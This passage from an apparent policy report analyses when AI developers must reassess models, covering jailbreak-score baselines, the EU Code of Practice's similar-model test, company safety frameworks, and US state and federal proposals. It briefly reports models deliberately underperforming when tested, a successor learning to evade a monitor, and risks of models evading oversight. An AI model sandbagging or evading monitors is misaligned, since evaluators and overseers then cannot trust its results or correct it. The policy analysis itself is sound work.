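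In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft. It had not published a revised version, and no other developer appears to have adopted the scale. Anthropic has used the scale's terms when reporting on Fable 5.1.

### When strict conditions are no longer needed

As the Log4Shell example showed, a jailbreak's score can fall to zero without any change in the model, once other tools can do what the jailbreak makes possible. Strict release conditions can become unnecessary for the same reason, because restricting an ability that attackers can get elsewhere still burdens defenders but no longer hinders attackers much. Conditions can also become unnecessary because safeguards improve, which is closer to the official explanation for Fable 5's return. Developers and governments should therefore review restrictions on old models as well as deciding whether to restrict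 new ones.

An obvious objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a jailbreak counts as serious only if it lets attackers complete at least 10 percentage points more of some set of attacks than the best available alternative. Five successive models each add 8 points, and each becomes the alternative with which assessors compare the next. No jailbreak is ever serious by this rule, but attackers end up 40 points better off. (The numbers are invented.)

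A developer's own models can also raise the baseline. When Anthropic compared Fable 5's exploit demonstration with what other models could do, five of the eight models it named were its own. It later allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, partly because anyone could already use Opus 5 to do this.

The Log4Shell example makes the moving baseline look safer than it is. Scanners now detect that flaw, so defenders can find and remove it before an attacker exploits it. But a score can also fall to zero just because a second model has become as dangerous as the first, even though defenders have repaired nothing. Both cases get the same score, although the danger has fallen only in the Log4Shell case.

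The objection shows that assessors must be strict about what counts as available, but not that a developer should block abilities everyone can already get, since attackers would switch to another model. An ability in an open-weight model should raise the baseline, because nobody can recall the weights, but one that is blocked by effective classifiers or offered only to vetted users should not. Hosted models fall in between, because their developers could still block the ability later. If they did, a restriction that had lapsed because of those models might have to return.

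Even a strict baseline measures only what one more jailbreak adds, so governments also need to track everything attackers can already do, which is still increasing. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working without human help, took over a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute had hardened without planting a route for an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If another developer's model could soon do the same, a jailbreak that unlocked this ability might score zero, even though real networks of this kind would be no safer.

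## Rules on reusing safety evidence and on imposing stricter conditions

When the United States government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it had no settled rule for how much new evidence a stronger model needs before release, although the European Union has one. American state laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own rules, and Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model.

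### The European test for a similar model

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties have been binding since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

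Under the Code, a developer must identify a new model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable before putting the model on the market. If the risks aren't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the process. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Independent experts must normally test the model too. The developer also sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

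A developer can skip the outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The earlier model can serve as the reference if:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report;
- the developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards, which the Code presumes for a company's own models;
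- there is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if:

- the developer has looked for new risks and foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error (the developer may disregard a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk);
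- no known difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there is no other good reason to expect one.

The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and apply the test to each risk separately. A model might therefore pass the test for biological weapons and fail it for cyberattacks. The test also compares specific versions of models, so the developer can't apply the general version's result to a permissive version.

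A developer whose new model passes the test does not have to arrange outside testing, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still carry out its own assessment and explain in the Model Report why the model passes.

### Two invented successors

Suppose the reference model solves 60% of the tasks on an exploit-building benchmark and costs $10 per attempt. Its developer wants to release a successor that also solves 60% but costs $9 per attempt.

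The cheaper model meets the benchmark condition. Its price still matters, because the Code lists scalability among the sources of risk. Take an attacker with $1,000 to spend, whose attempts against a difficult target each have a 0.5% chance of success. With the reference model, they can afford 100 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With the cheaper model, the attacker can afford 111 attempts, which raises the chance of success to about 43%. The developer could reasonably argue that this increase isn't material. If the successor cost only $1 per attempt, the same attacker could make 1,000 attempts and would have a 99% chance of success. That model should fail the test, even though the benchmark scores would still be equal.

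The developer must also check the safeguards. For example, it can't claim that retrained activation classifiers are as good as the old ones until it has tested them.

Suppose another successor solves 75% of the tasks and has the same safeguards as the reference model. It fails the benchmark condition, because a gain of 15 points is neither minor nor within a negligible margin of error. The same safeguards don't make up for this gain, because each attempt that gets past them can now do more damage, as the expected-harm calculation near the beginning showed.

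Better safeguards wouldn't help the stronger model meet the benchmark condition either, because that condition concerns only ability. Robustness is harder to measure than ability, and the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly found jailbreaks that OpenAI's own testing had missed. Developers that rely on better safeguards to offset greater ability therefore most need outside testers, though the condition may seem unfair to those that have greatly improved their classifiers.

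The developer can still release a stronger model that fails the test if a new assessment, including the outside tests, shows that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's April forecast could therefore be right about a model that fails. The existing safeguards might well be sufficient, but the developer would need new evidence to show it.

The test depends on the quality of its benchmarks. If both models score 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench, their scores do little to show which is more dangerous. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude benchmarks that have become too easy. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. The Code requires developers to minimise this risk, but Apollo's experience with Astra suggests that this is difficult.

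The Code doesn't expressly stop a developer from using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next, so a series of small capability gains could produce a much more capable model without any step failing the comparison.

### When old European evidence expires

A developer may need a new assessment even if it hasn't built a new model. Under the Code, it must update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Reasons can include further training, new tools, more computing power per task, a serious incident involving a similar model, or a discovery that the old tests were misleading. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

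These triggers suit jailbreak tests, whose results can go out of date when another company releases a stronger model.

For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has up to six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped. That is a long time at the current pace of releases. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within five months.

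If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must restrict, delay or withdraw the model. The Code's examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users. The AI Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Code is less demanding for internal models. Developers must run lighter checks throughout development and may continue to develop or use a model only if its risks are acceptable. But the full assessment is normally due just before a model goes on the market, so a company that keeps its strongest model internal might never have to complete one, unless the lighter checks reveal a reason to.

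### How the companies decide

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that governs when they reassess a model:

| Policy | What triggers a new assessment | Less restricted versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A release that could reach a level of danger no existing Safeguards Report addresses, including a minor update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability | Need a new assessment if the change in access makes the old report inapplicable |
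| Anthropic, July 2026 | A regular report every three to six months, with an extra analysis for a significantly more capable public model | Vetted users may get exemptions from classifiers; similar models may share one analysis |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The first outside release of a new frontier model; for later versions, a material gain in ability that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | A release to a few trusted testers may skip the assessment if the company judges the risk acceptable |

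None of the three always requires a separate assessment of a less restricted version. OpenAI comes closest, because it separates the claim that attackers can't jailbreak a model from the claim that vetted users won't cause severe harm with it. A permissive model makes the first claim irrelevant, so OpenAI has to support the second with evidence about the users.

In May 2026, OpenAI supplemented its 2025 framework with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements. The new document covers smaller disasters than the 2025 framework does, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. It applies to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. OpenAI says the 2025 framework remains the foundation of its approach.

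Anthropic's policy changed more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy matched each level of ability with required protections, and Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced this with a set of plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to meet alone. Anthropic's reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

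Anthropic still promises to delay some models. If it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also wait if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Once a model can help create novel weapons, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of requests. It therefore commits to more coverage for a more dangerous model, but not to more robustness. It does recommend more robustness for the industry, with safeguards that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak reliably.

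The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's strictest release conditions in 2026 concerned them. It does not specify how much better a successor must be at building exploits before Anthropic has to strengthen its cyber safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the closest to the European test. The company first checks whether a later version of a model is materially more capable, using general benchmarks and sometimes a quick test of dangerous abilities. It repeats the full assessment only if the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Unlike the EU test, the framework doesn't require all the scores to stay level, so a more capable version can avoid a full assessment if the company judges that its reasons still hold.

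Google DeepMind decides whether safeguards are sufficient by considering how well they work, how many people will have access to the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other public models can do. Once a model reaches one of the company's critical levels, the company also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these levels covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight. Reaching it triggers regular checks, including checks of high-risk internal use.

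*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the lower levels but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The same criticism applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior officer approve the risk report. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the company's oversight trust asks for one.

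### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report before or when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators.

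SB 53 lets developers decide what counts as a substantial modification, as long as they explain their method in a published framework, and it sets no level of safety that a model must reach. Both invented successors would need much the same report if they were new models above the computing threshold. The developer of the stronger one could rely on old tests if its own framework allowed this and it described its assessment honestly. A very efficient successor might fall outside the law by staying below the threshold, even if it was more dangerous than its predecessor.

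SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also regularly send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's emergency office.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

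Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Because they are annual, an auditor may not examine a company's decision to reuse old evidence until months after the model's release. Even so, developers have more reason to record their reasoning carefully if they know an outsider will check it.

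### Proposals in Congress

The federal government has no general power to approve models. Its June directive relied on export law, and the review process in that month's executive order is voluntary. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would change this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

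| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Proposed | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Proposed | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican supporter | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended harm that models do to third parties |

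The MONITOR Act would affect the reuse of evidence most. An American developer can now decide for itself that old tests are good enough. If it needed approval, it would also have to convince a regulator. The cheaper hypothetical successor could then wait as long as the stronger one, unless the regulator had a quick procedure for similar models.

Approval before release wouldn't cover a model that a company never releases. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also address risky internal uses of advanced models. The SAFE AI Act could help, because evaluators inside a company might see its internal models. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

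### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, whether a model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has it, the model stays restricted until the developer shows that the risks are acceptable. If the government has it, the developer can release the model unless officials show that it is too dangerous.

OpenAI already accepts part of this burden when it rates its models. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and in August tightened its controls on Astra, because it could not rule out that the models had reached the relevant thresholds. But OpenAI also decides whether the safeguards for each rating are sufficient, and inconclusive evidence affects that decision less predictably. It released GPT-5.5 although the UK AI Security Institute had been unable to check OpenAI's final fix for a universal jailbreak.

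The argument for assessing every model afresh is that nobody knows in advance which differences between models will matter. A successor may have learned to evade a monitor, or its refusals may have weakened during training, both of which happened in 2026.

The main objection is the time required. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI released six models between 3 September and 17 November 2026, about 54 working days. Testing them one after another for 20 days each would have taken 120 working days. Evaluators can work in parallel, but few people have the necessary skills, and Apollo had only three days to test Astra.

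Assessing models more often can also make the assessments worse. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its routine assessments from three months to six because its teams were spending their time on repeated tests instead of on more thorough ones and better methods. Delay also leaves defenders working with weaker tools.

These objections are convincing for the cheaper hypothetical successor but not for the more capable one. The European test sensibly requires inexpensive checks first, and outside testing when capability has increased. It would be better if it also required the developer to repeat a short attack on the safeguards each time, because safeguards can weaken even when benchmark scores don't change.

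People also disagree about whether to set fixed thresholds or judge case by case. If a company promises to act at a fixed threshold, outsiders can see whether it has kept the promise, and managers have less room to reinterpret the promise when a competitor is about to launch. Anthropic's old commitment to pause had this advantage. But thresholds can be hard to define for abilities nobody has seen yet. Anthropic came to regard its lists of required controls as too rigid, and revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026.

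Judging each case avoids relying on lists that go out of date, but the decision then depends on how vague words are interpreted. OpenAI's policy refers to "significant" changes, Google DeepMind's to "material" ones, and Anthropic's to "significantly more capable" models. People could reasonably disagree about whether a five-point gain on a benchmark qualifies, and a company that wants to release a model quickly has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

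A rule could combine the two approaches by fixing in advance how large a gain in ability requires new outside tests, then leaving experts to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. The trigger would be easy to check, and the experts could still consider new kinds of attack and new protections.

Developers know their models best and can respond to a new jailbreak within hours, which is a good reason to let them make many day-to-day decisions. But they lose money when they delay a release, and each can cite the others' weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer. These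 conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause is also an argument for regulation. If competition keeps any one company from being much more careful than the others, a public authority can impose the same conditions on all of them. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. It adds that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers wouldn't need a new one for each release.

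The government's hasty decision in June is the best argument against giving officials wide discretion. A regulator with the power to approve every release could make similar mistakes more often. Deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. Exempting similar models would give the regulator more time for new or permissive ones.

Even a well-designed law may take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it, while OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in less than a year.
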